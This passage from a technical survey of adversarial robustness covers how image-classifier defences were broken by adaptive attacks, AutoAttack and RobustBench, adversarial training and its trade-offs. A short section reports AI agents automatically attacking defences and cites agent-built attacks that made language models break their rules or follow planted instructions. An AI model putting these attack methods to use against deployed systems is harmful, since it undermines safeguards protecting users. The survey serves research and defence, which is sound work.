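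- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Trying 100,000 random points within the budget should not outperform a directed search.
- **A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.

These checks are easy to run, but a defence can pass all of them and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in one detector's published evaluation, but they then evaded the detector completely. The earlier attacks had optimised the wrong objective.

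### The 2018 and 2020 re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defences with proofs and one whose designers claimed only black-box security. They attacked each defence within the threat model its designers had chosen, so nobody could dismiss the results on the grounds that the attack fell outside that model.

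Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the seventh. One of the six was a measure for recognising adversarial examples, which its inventors had not proposed as a defence. The other two defences were adversarial training methods, which kept accuracies of 47% and 15%, the second at half the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either accuracy below what the method's designers had claimed.

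According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences that their designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three major conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and circumvented all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

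Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences in their 2020 study to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the failure of all 13 does not give a failure rate for the whole field. The 2018 study comes closer to giving one, because it covered every defence of its kind at one conference. However, Tramèr and colleagues published results for every defence they selected, and most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

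These attacks by the defences' own designers failed because they were poorly chosen or designed, since Tramèr and colleagues could replace them using existing techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own. Others had combined several goals in one loss, which is hard to optimise, or had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

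One system shows how this last mistake happens. A classifier names a class, and a separate detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of the wrong classes' detectors in general. Only the predicted class's detector matters, so the attack used part of its budget on irrelevant changes. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and reduced the system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. This suggests that stronger attacks would reduce it little further, though they concede that such evidence can never be conclusive.

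Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. They kept as close as possible to plain gradient descent with a suitable loss and added other components only when that failed, because it is much easier to find out why a simple attack fails.

### AutoAttack

Few designers can be expected to attack their own work as skilfully as Tramèr and colleagues. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which requires no tuning and combines four attacks:

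- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. The first step is twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves the step size if progress has stalled, and continues from the best point so far.
- **APGD with the difference of logits ratio** uses another loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** searches for the smallest change that alters the label, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, also with nine target classes.
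- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The three white-box attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The second loss deals with a kind of masking that needs no special defence at all. Suppose a network gives the correct class a logit of 10 and the next two classes 6 and 2. With only these three classes, softmax assigns the correct one a probability of about 98%, and cross-entropy has a usable gradient. If someone multiplies all the logits by 100, every label stays the same and the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. The difference of logits ratio divides the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival by the gap between the first and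 third classes, and puts a minus sign in front:

−(10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = −0.5

After the multiplication it is −(1,000 − 600) / (1,000 − 200), which is still −0.5. The targeted version in AutoAttack has a slightly different denominator, but the multiplication doesn't change its value either.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Using several different attacks was important because each did badly on at least one model. On its worst model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the other attacks did. The largest such gap for the targeted ratio version of APGD was under 12 points.

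AutoAttack is still not adaptive, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. Of four defences that both groups had attacked, Tramèr and colleagues found two that they had broken completely but AutoAttack had broken only partly. One network that partly resisted AutoAttack uses an activation function designed to break up gradients. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. *RobustBench* reports that running Square Attack with thirty restarts instead of one reduced this to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced a similar network's accuracy to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points near each image.

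### What RobustBench admits

The *RobustBench* ranking includes only networks on which AutoAttack is fairly reliable. It excludes defences whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that run an optimisation loop for every input. The paper's reasons are that such features often hinder gradient attacks without making the network more robust, and that no standard test works well for all of them.

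To enter the leaderboard, designers must have a public paper and provide the trained network. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. If Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the white-box attacks achieved, the leaderboard flags the entry as potentially unreliable, in line with the second of the five signs above. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard shows the lowest known accuracy beside the accuracy under AutoAttack.

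These rules exclude much of the field. JPEG compression is excluded because it includes a rounding step, random resizing because it is random, and Defense-GAN because it searches for a matching image each time. Detectors that reject images are excluded because they aren't plain classifiers. The leaderboard is therefore informative about adversarial training and some modified networks, but a purifier's or detector's absence from it is not evidence for or against that defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls *RobustBench* the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but objects that it lists no ordinarily trained networks, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy the robust ones have lost.

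### Attacks by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool will ever evaluate a defence comprehensively. They were thinking of tools like AutoAttack, which run the same procedure every time. An AI agent (a language model that can write and run programs) might instead read a defence's code and design an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether agents can do this without human help.

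A search of more than 600,000 papers found 211 distinct defences of image classifiers with public code. Most of the code would not run, even after a few hours of work, but defences from 46 papers did, giving 51 working implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a self-study course, where they had been rewritten to be easy to analyse. For each defence, an agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy.

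The agent worked through four steps, from running the defence to a many-step attack. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations each model completed.

| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
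| Many-step attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The best model failed to compute a gradient for 20 of the 51 defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Masked gradients caused many of the failures after the gradient was computed. In one case, the agent gave a non-differentiable step a gradient that was nonzero but unrelated to the defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 defences in the course exercises, so untidy research code accounts for much of the difficulty.

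In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the exercises. No results for 2026 models seem to have appeared. The benchmark's public list of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Current agents could probably break more than 37% of the research implementations, because much of the difficulty was ordinary programming.

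Work on language models also suggests that the 2020 conclusion about automation was too broad. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods at making language models break their rules or follow planted instructions. But these agents were improving a measurable score, which is easier than finding out why an unfamiliar defence resists attack.

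### How much the attacker may know

Many defenders reply that real attackers do not have all this knowledge or computing power. Athalye and colleagues quote several such arguments from the papers they re-examined. Guo and colleagues, who transform images at random, considered it "particularly crucial" that the attacker does not know the random draws. Xie and colleagues, who resize and pad images at random, called an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". The designers of PixelDefend, a purifier, thought an attack through the whole system impractical because it would take too much computation and its gradients would vanish.

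The attack was feasible in all three cases. Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the defence makes its random draws but not what the draws will be, and their attack still reduced the accuracy of both randomised defences to 0%.

They accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the weights or the random values. But they think any convincing threat model should let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm, and submit queries. They also reject limits on computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the extra time doesn't make the first defence more robust.

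Keeping the weights secret has some practical value. Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer attacks are often weak, even when the attacker's substitute model has the same architecture as the target, and that the best of them typically succeed less than half the time. An attacker who has neither the weights nor a way to submit queries may well fail against a defence that a white-box attacker would break, so Carlini and Wagner's dismissal of secret weights seems too strong for such cases. Much of this protection disappears once the attacker can submit queries, because attacks that use only the final label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run for long enough.

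A defender can reasonably claim robustness against a less informed attacker as long as they specify the budget and exactly what the attacker can see, because nobody can test the claim without those details.

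## Modified training data: adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, was the only approach that proved as robust as claimed when Athalye and colleagues attacked a set of defences in 2018. The trained network needs no added module and classifies images as fast as an ordinary one. However, training takes much longer, and the network is less accurate on unaltered images.

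### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted change could cause:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over labelled images (x, y), and S is the set of all changes within the perturbation budget. The inner maximisation attacks a network with fixed weights, and the outer minimisation trains the network. If the whole expression were close to zero, hardly any image could be turned into an adversarial example, whatever the attack. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so in practice PGD approximates it. Robustness to all attacks is then expected rather than guaranteed, and experiments have to confirm it.

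The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack every image in the batch, using the network's current weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 each, from a random starting point within the budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with the original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

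The defender has to attack the images again each time the weights change, because a perturbation that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Restarting the attack several times within one batch brings no benefit, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used in training.

Step 3 needs a justification because updating the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, provides one for continuously differentiable functions. If the defender computes the gradient of the loss with the worst perturbation held fixed, a small step against that gradient will lower the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because the usual activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore rely on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during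 their training runs.

### What happens to weak features

The two-input classifier from the first section, with weights (2, −1), mislabels the input (0.5, 0.2) after an attack with ε = 0.3 moves it to (0.2, 0.5). With weights (2, 0), the score at the attacked point is 0.4 and the label stays correct. Changing the second input no longer affects the score.

Adversarial training leads to such weights. At the attacked point, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is about (−0.10, −0.26). One update with a learning rate of 1 gives the weights (2.10, −0.74) and raises the score under the same attack to 0.05. Further updates bring the second weight up to zero but cannot raise it much above zero. Once that weight is positive, the worst attack lowers the second input from 0.2 to −0.1 instead of raising it, and the next update pushes the weight down again. Ordinary training would keep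 increasing the weight, because the second input's original value of 0.2 is positive.

The first input keeps its weight because an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can reduce its value from 0.5 to 0.2 but cannot make it negative. A feature smaller than the budget is useless against the best attack, however informative it is on clean data.

On clean data the loss of that feature can hurt. Take the input (−0.1, −0.4), with the true label +1. The weights (2, −1) give a score of 0.2, which is right, and the weights (2, 0) give −0.2, which is wrong. The original classifier had this input right only because of the second feature. (It would have lost it under attack anyway.)

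In real networks, adversarial training substantially lowers accuracy on clean images. The wider of two CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% with ordinary training but 87.3% with adversarial training. Very small networks that could learn to classify clean images learned nothing useful from PGD examples and assigned every image to the same class. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked images. This is plausible because a boundary that keeps its distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

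### TRADES and weight perturbation

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes the balance between the two accuracies a setting that the designer can choose. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · max_{δ ∈ S} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities for the changed image depart from its probabilities for the clean one. This term penalises only a change in output and doesn't use the label. With β = 5, the example classifier's loss falls from 0.84 with weights (2, −1) to about 0.5 with weights (2, 0), mostly because its output changes less under attack.

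A higher β should increase robustness and lower clean accuracy, but robustness improves only up to a point. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised β from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6, so the higher settings were worse on both measures. The usual value is 5 for WideResNets, the convolutional networks used in most of this research.

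Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images. Before each update, the algorithm shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that keep the loss low when they change slightly, and such weights tend to work better on new images.

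RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* allows both methods to be compared with the basic method of Mądry and colleagues, because its leaderboard of late 2020 includes three networks of the same design trained without additional images. The basic method has a robust accuracy of 44.04% and a clean accuracy of 87.14%. TRADES has 53.08% and 84.92%, and weight perturbation has 56.17% and 85.36%, which is better than TRADES on both measures.

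### Single-step training and its collapse

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, much like a training step. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. An obvious way to save compute is to train with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead.

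Mądry and colleagues trained networks on single-step adversarial examples and found that at 8/255 the networks had no resistance to PGD. A single step produces a very restricted set of adversarial examples, and a network can learn to resist those without resisting any others. Later versions did better by starting from a random point. One of them, *Fast is better than free*, scored 43.21% on the 2020 leaderboard with a fairly small network, less than a point below Mądry and colleagues' much larger one.

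But single-step training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls to almost nothing while clean accuracy stays high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four single-step methods on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 2/255, all four work, with robust accuracies between 71% and 76%. At 12/255, plain FGSM gives 80.23% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, and FGSM with a random start also has 0% robust accuracy. A version that adds noise to the image before the step has 30.17% robust accuracy, and the paper's own method, which changes the norm used for the step, has 32.13%.

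The collapse is a form of gradient masking caused by the training itself. The loss becomes so curved around the training images that one large step along the gradient no longer leads to an adversarial example. The attack used in training then fails, so the training loss is low and training does not correct the problem. A designer who tests only with FGSM will not notice the collapse.

Shortcuts that use more computation can also fail. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained and tested at the same perturbation budget. FreeAT, which reuses each gradient computation for both the weights and the perturbation, reaches 40.23% at 8/255 and 28.04% at 12/255, then drops to 0% at 16/255. Ten-step PGD training declines gradually, from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.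 Shortcuts therefore seem acceptable for small perturbation budgets, provided that someone tests the network with a strong attack before using it.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often get worse with long training, which ordinary networks usually tolerate well. This decline is called robust overfitting. It affects networks trained with strong attacks and is slow, unlike the collapse of single-step training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the typical course for a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the test images jumps at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the training schedule first cuts the learning rate, then falls significantly as training continues.

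The simplest remedy is to stop training early. A common procedure is to set aside 1,024 training images, attack them with 40 PGD steps after each epoch, and keep the weights that perform best. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, which made the problem widely known, reaches 53.42% on the 2020 leaderboard, slightly above TRADES, although with a larger network. Some of the apparent progress in loss functions may therefore have come from when training stopped.

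Label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1, also helps. The more basic problem is a shortage of images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can memorise the correct labels for the attacked versions of all of them without learning anything that applies to new images. Wu and colleagues, who had 50 million extra images, simply used the weights from the end of training.

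### Training images from generative models

Designers first looked for more photographs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reached 59.53% with additional unlabelled photographs, and larger networks with extra photographs reached 65.87% in 2020. Generative models then made it possible to produce any number of additional images.

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise step by step. The defender trains one on CIFAR-10, uses it to generate millions of new pictures of the ten classes, and runs adversarial training on a mixture of generated and real ones. The *RobustBench* leaderboard gives a fairly direct comparison. A WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.14% and a clean accuracy of 85.29%. A network of the same design trained with 100 million generated images has 66.10% and 88.74%. Other training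 details also differed, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

Wu and colleagues varied only the mixture. Their smaller transformer trained for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images, and they tested it with 40 PGD steps:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
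| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both accuracies rise by about 17 points. Transformers overfit badly on small datasets, so a convolutional network would gain less, but the direction agrees with the leaderboard. Real images hardly matter in the final mixture. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise trained a network on generated images alone and obtained 71.7% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.27%. (The generator had learned from the real images, of course, so the network still depended on them indirectly.)

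The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. The FID of their seven sets of generated images ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Additional computing power was best used mainly to enlarge the network when the images were poor, and to enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate when they were good.

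### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

The table follows the best-known networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack or from a slightly stronger test.

| Year | Network or change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
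| 2020 | Larger network, additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Generated images instead | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Redesigned WideResNet | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Network sized by scaling laws | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| 2025 | Vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

MeanSparse topped the leaderboard in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench*. It takes an adversarially trained network and inserts operators that suppress small variations in its internal features, so it combines modified training data with a modified network. It has the same design as the scaling study's 2024 network, which suggests that the inserted operators account for most of the 1.6-point difference.

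The transformer of Wu and colleagues is almost as robust and has the best clean accuracy in the table. They ran AutoAttack themselves. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the maintainers have not tested theirs. Training took 10,000 epochs, which at the speed they report is about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a substantial part of a Google supercomputer.

MeanSparse, applied to the large transformer Swin-L, also leads on ImageNet at 4/255, with a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. The record for robust accuracy was 59.56% shortly before. *VanillaBench* reports that the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.56% for those from 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. Additional images contributed little to the gains on ImageNet, as 29 of the 30 networks on this leaderboard use none. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024)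 attributes the gains to larger models such as Swin-L, and identifies the attacks during training as the main obstacle to further growth.

The two leading scores are not comparable because the perturbation budget for ImageNet is half as large. On both datasets, the best network still misclassifies at least a quarter of the attacked images.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary classifier is used for comparison. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points below the best ordinary classifier (99.50%). Because that classifier has a different design, *VanillaBench* also compares robust networks with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. It has matches for 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks, and the robust versions are 7.9 points less accurate on average. On ImageNet, it has matches for all 30 networks, and the average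 gap is 8.5 points.

*VanillaBench* appears to mix up two datasets in its figure for CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The best network on CIFAR-100 has a robust accuracy of 44.78% and a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which the paper reports as 20.21 points below that of its ordinary counterpart. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the value the paper uses for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. The average gap of 14 points for the ten networks with a direct match is more credible.

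### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted curves to the results. For images of perfect quality their main formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. When the images are imperfect, B and E depend on image quality. The fit gives a remaining loss of 0.56 for one of the better generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one.

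According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million weights and the same training budget reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more. With a larger budget and 500 million training samples, Bartoldson and colleagues obtained the 73.71% in the table.

From the same curves, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time. Their best network needed a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the curves by almost nine orders of magnitude, and it rests on a single type of network. It is good evidence that enlarging WideResNets will not solve the problem, but much weaker evidence for exactly where accuracy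 will level off.

To find out what the remaining errors were, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. For GPT-4, given the same task, the figure is 85.31%.

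Some of the attacked images no longer showed what their label claimed. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, because the attack had changed the image so that it looked like a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

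The human estimate and the predicted ceiling both lie near 90%, but they may agree partly by chance. The human figure comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study. It depends on which network was attacked, since attacks on more robust networks produce images that are more likely to deceive people. It does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them. Even so, 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, because a budget of 8/255 was enough to change what some of the pictures show.

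Since then the record has risen by less than two points. The transformer of Wu and colleagues suggests that the curves for WideResNets do not hold for every design. Even its smaller version matched the previous record holder with a third of the weights. No published network has come close to 80% on the full test set.

### Attacks outside the trained budget

Adversarial training minimises the loss over one set of changes and doesn't guarantee protection against any others. In the linear example, some protection does carry over. The smallest change in the l2 norm that flips the label has length 0.5 for the weights (2, 0), compared with 0.36 for (2, −1). In the l-infinity norm, the classifier now fails when the attacker's budget exceeds 0.5, instead of 0.27.

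Mądry and colleagues found the same pattern. Their networks did at least as well below the trained budget as at it. Their MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.3, lost its robustness abruptly just above that value. It still did well against changes with an l2 norm of up to 4.5, which are large enough to confuse people. However, they tested this only with PGD, and a stronger attack might have found more adversarial examples.

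*Auto-ART* (2026) ran attacks in three norms on ten CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, all trained for l-infinity changes. It reports worst-case failures that cannot be seen from the l-infinity figure alone. However, some of its settings are extreme. Its l-infinity budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual one for colour photographs, so failing there does not show that a network is particularly weak. The top network on the l2 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 87.28% at a budget of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 95.51%, which gives an idea of what training for the right norm can achieve.

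Adversarially trained networks can be worse than ordinary ones at handling changes that nobody designed as attacks, such as bad weather. The documentation of *RobustBench* includes a small test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

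Adversarial patches far exceed the perturbation budget. A 5-by-5-pixel patch covers 75 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker can set each of them to anything, so a value may change by up to 255/255, about 32 times the limit used in training. Training with the l-infinity objective includes no such images, so a high score on the leaderboard is no reason to expect resistance to patches. The defender can include patches, or changes in other norms, in step 2 of the algorithm, but this requires more computation and works only for kinds of attack that the defender has thought of.

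### Whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) argues that the conflict comes from the data, so no training method can remove it. The proof uses an artificial problem with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. For example, there could be 100 of them, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 when the label is +1 and −0.3 when it is −1.

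The average of the 100 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.6 can move every mean from 0.3 to −0.3, and the same rule is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, because a shift of 0.6 leaves +1 positive. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

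No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy in this setting. Consider an input with a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1. It may be a clean example of −1 whose strong feature is wrong, or an attacked example of +1, and a classifier cannot tell the two apart. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, it has to answer −1, which is wrong if the input was attacked. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. With 99% clean accuracy, for example, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%. The bound holds even with unlimited training data.

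The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how closely photographs resemble the artificial problem. If the conflict on CIFAR-10 were entirely of this kind, additional images should not raise both clean and robust accuracy. Yet both rose by 17 points in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and from 2017 to 2025 the best robust accuracy rose by about 30 points while clean accuracy also improved. Much of the early loss must have come from too little data and networks that were too small. The best transformer's clean accuracy, 95.76%, is slightly higher than Mądry and colleagues' network achieved with ordinary training.

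Earlier reports that the trade-off had disappeared are less persuasive. Several variants of adversarial training from 2019 had clean accuracies of 90% to 93%, well above those of other methods. On the 2020 leaderboard, four of them have robust accuracies between 29% and 37% under AutoAttack, lower than that of the basic method from 2017. Their designers had kept clean accuracy high by giving up robustness, and weaker attacks had not revealed the loss.

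There is still a gap of almost four points to the best ordinary classifier, and of about twelve on ImageNet. More data and better architectures will probably narrow it further. It is doubtful that the gap can close completely at a budget of 8/255, because the invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues show that some pictures of different classes lie within that distance of each other. A network that gives one label to everything within the budget must therefore misclassify at least one picture that people would recognise. It is unknown how often this reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs, because an attack produced those pictures and few of them may occur naturally.

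## Modified networks: changing the loss, the layers or the activations

Adversarial training is slow and lowers clean accuracy, so many researchers have tried to make the network less sensitive while training it on ordinary images. They have changed the loss, the labels, the activation functions, and the way several layers or networks combine their predictions. These defences stopped the attacks their designers tried, but other researchers attacked some of them again, and most of those lost nearly all of their reported accuracy. The changes supported by better evidence are modest additions to adversarially trained networks.

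### Penalising the input gradient

An attack works by finding pixels whose change makes the loss rise steeply. Input-gradient regularisation adds this steepness to the training loss:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

The designer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. The method is closely related to adversarial training. For a small l2 budget ε, the worst loss an attacker can cause is roughly L + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₂, so an attack raises the loss only slightly when the gradient is small. For an l-infinity budget, the sum of the absolute gradient entries replaces the l2 norm.

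The approximation gets worse as the budget grows. For the two-input classifier from the first section, the gradient at (0.5, 0.2) is (−0.62, 0.31), and with ε = 0.3 the formula gives a rise in loss of 0.28. The actual rise is 0.37, because the loss gets steeper towards the boundary. In a deep network the error can be much larger. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues raise this objection in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), arguing that limiting the sensitivity to infinitesimal changes constrains the network only very close to the training images.

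A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. Multiplying the example's weights by ten, to (20, −10), raises the score at (0.5, 0.2) from 0.8 to 8. The loss there becomes almost flat, and the squared gradient norm falls from 0.48 to about 0.00006. The boundary between the labels does not move, so (0.2, 0.5) still fools the classifier. Training images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it limit this effect, because larger weights make the loss steeper at those images.

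Akhtar and Mian report that Ross and Doshi-Velez combined the penalty with adversarial training and obtained very good robustness to the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Neither attack is a strong test today. The penalty also almost doubles the computation needed for training, because the training algorithm has to differentiate a gradient.

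Deep contractive networks, by Gu and Rigazio, apply a similar penalty to every layer. Gu and Rigazio had first put a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier. It removed much of the perturbation, but the two networks together could be even more vulnerable than the classifier alone, since an attacker can compute gradients through both. They therefore penalised the sensitivity of each layer's output h_j to the output of the layer before it:

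L(x, y) + Σ_j λ_j · ‖∂h_j/∂h_{j−1}‖²

If no layer amplifies small changes much, the whole network cannot either. The reported robustness was reasonable against L-BFGS, the attack Szegedy and colleagues used to discover adversarial examples. But Akhtar and Mian note that many stronger attacks have appeared since, and they give no later accuracy for either kind of penalty.

A newer penalty acts on the gradient's direction instead of its size. In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) train a network beside a fixed reference network and add the cosine of the angle between their input gradients to the loss. When the gradients are at right angles, a small step that raises the reference network's loss leaves the other network's loss nearly unchanged. For perturbations of up to 0.05 on CIFAR-10, they report that robustness improved by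 36.7% against the fast gradient sign method and by 67.8% against PGD. These figures are for transfer attacks only. An attacker who has the weights or can query the network does not need a substitute whose gradients resemble the reference network's.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network into a small one by training the small one on the large one's output probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used it as a defence, with both networks the same size. The procedure depends on a temperature T. The softmax function divides the logits by T before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more even.

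1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. For a badly written 7 they might be 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
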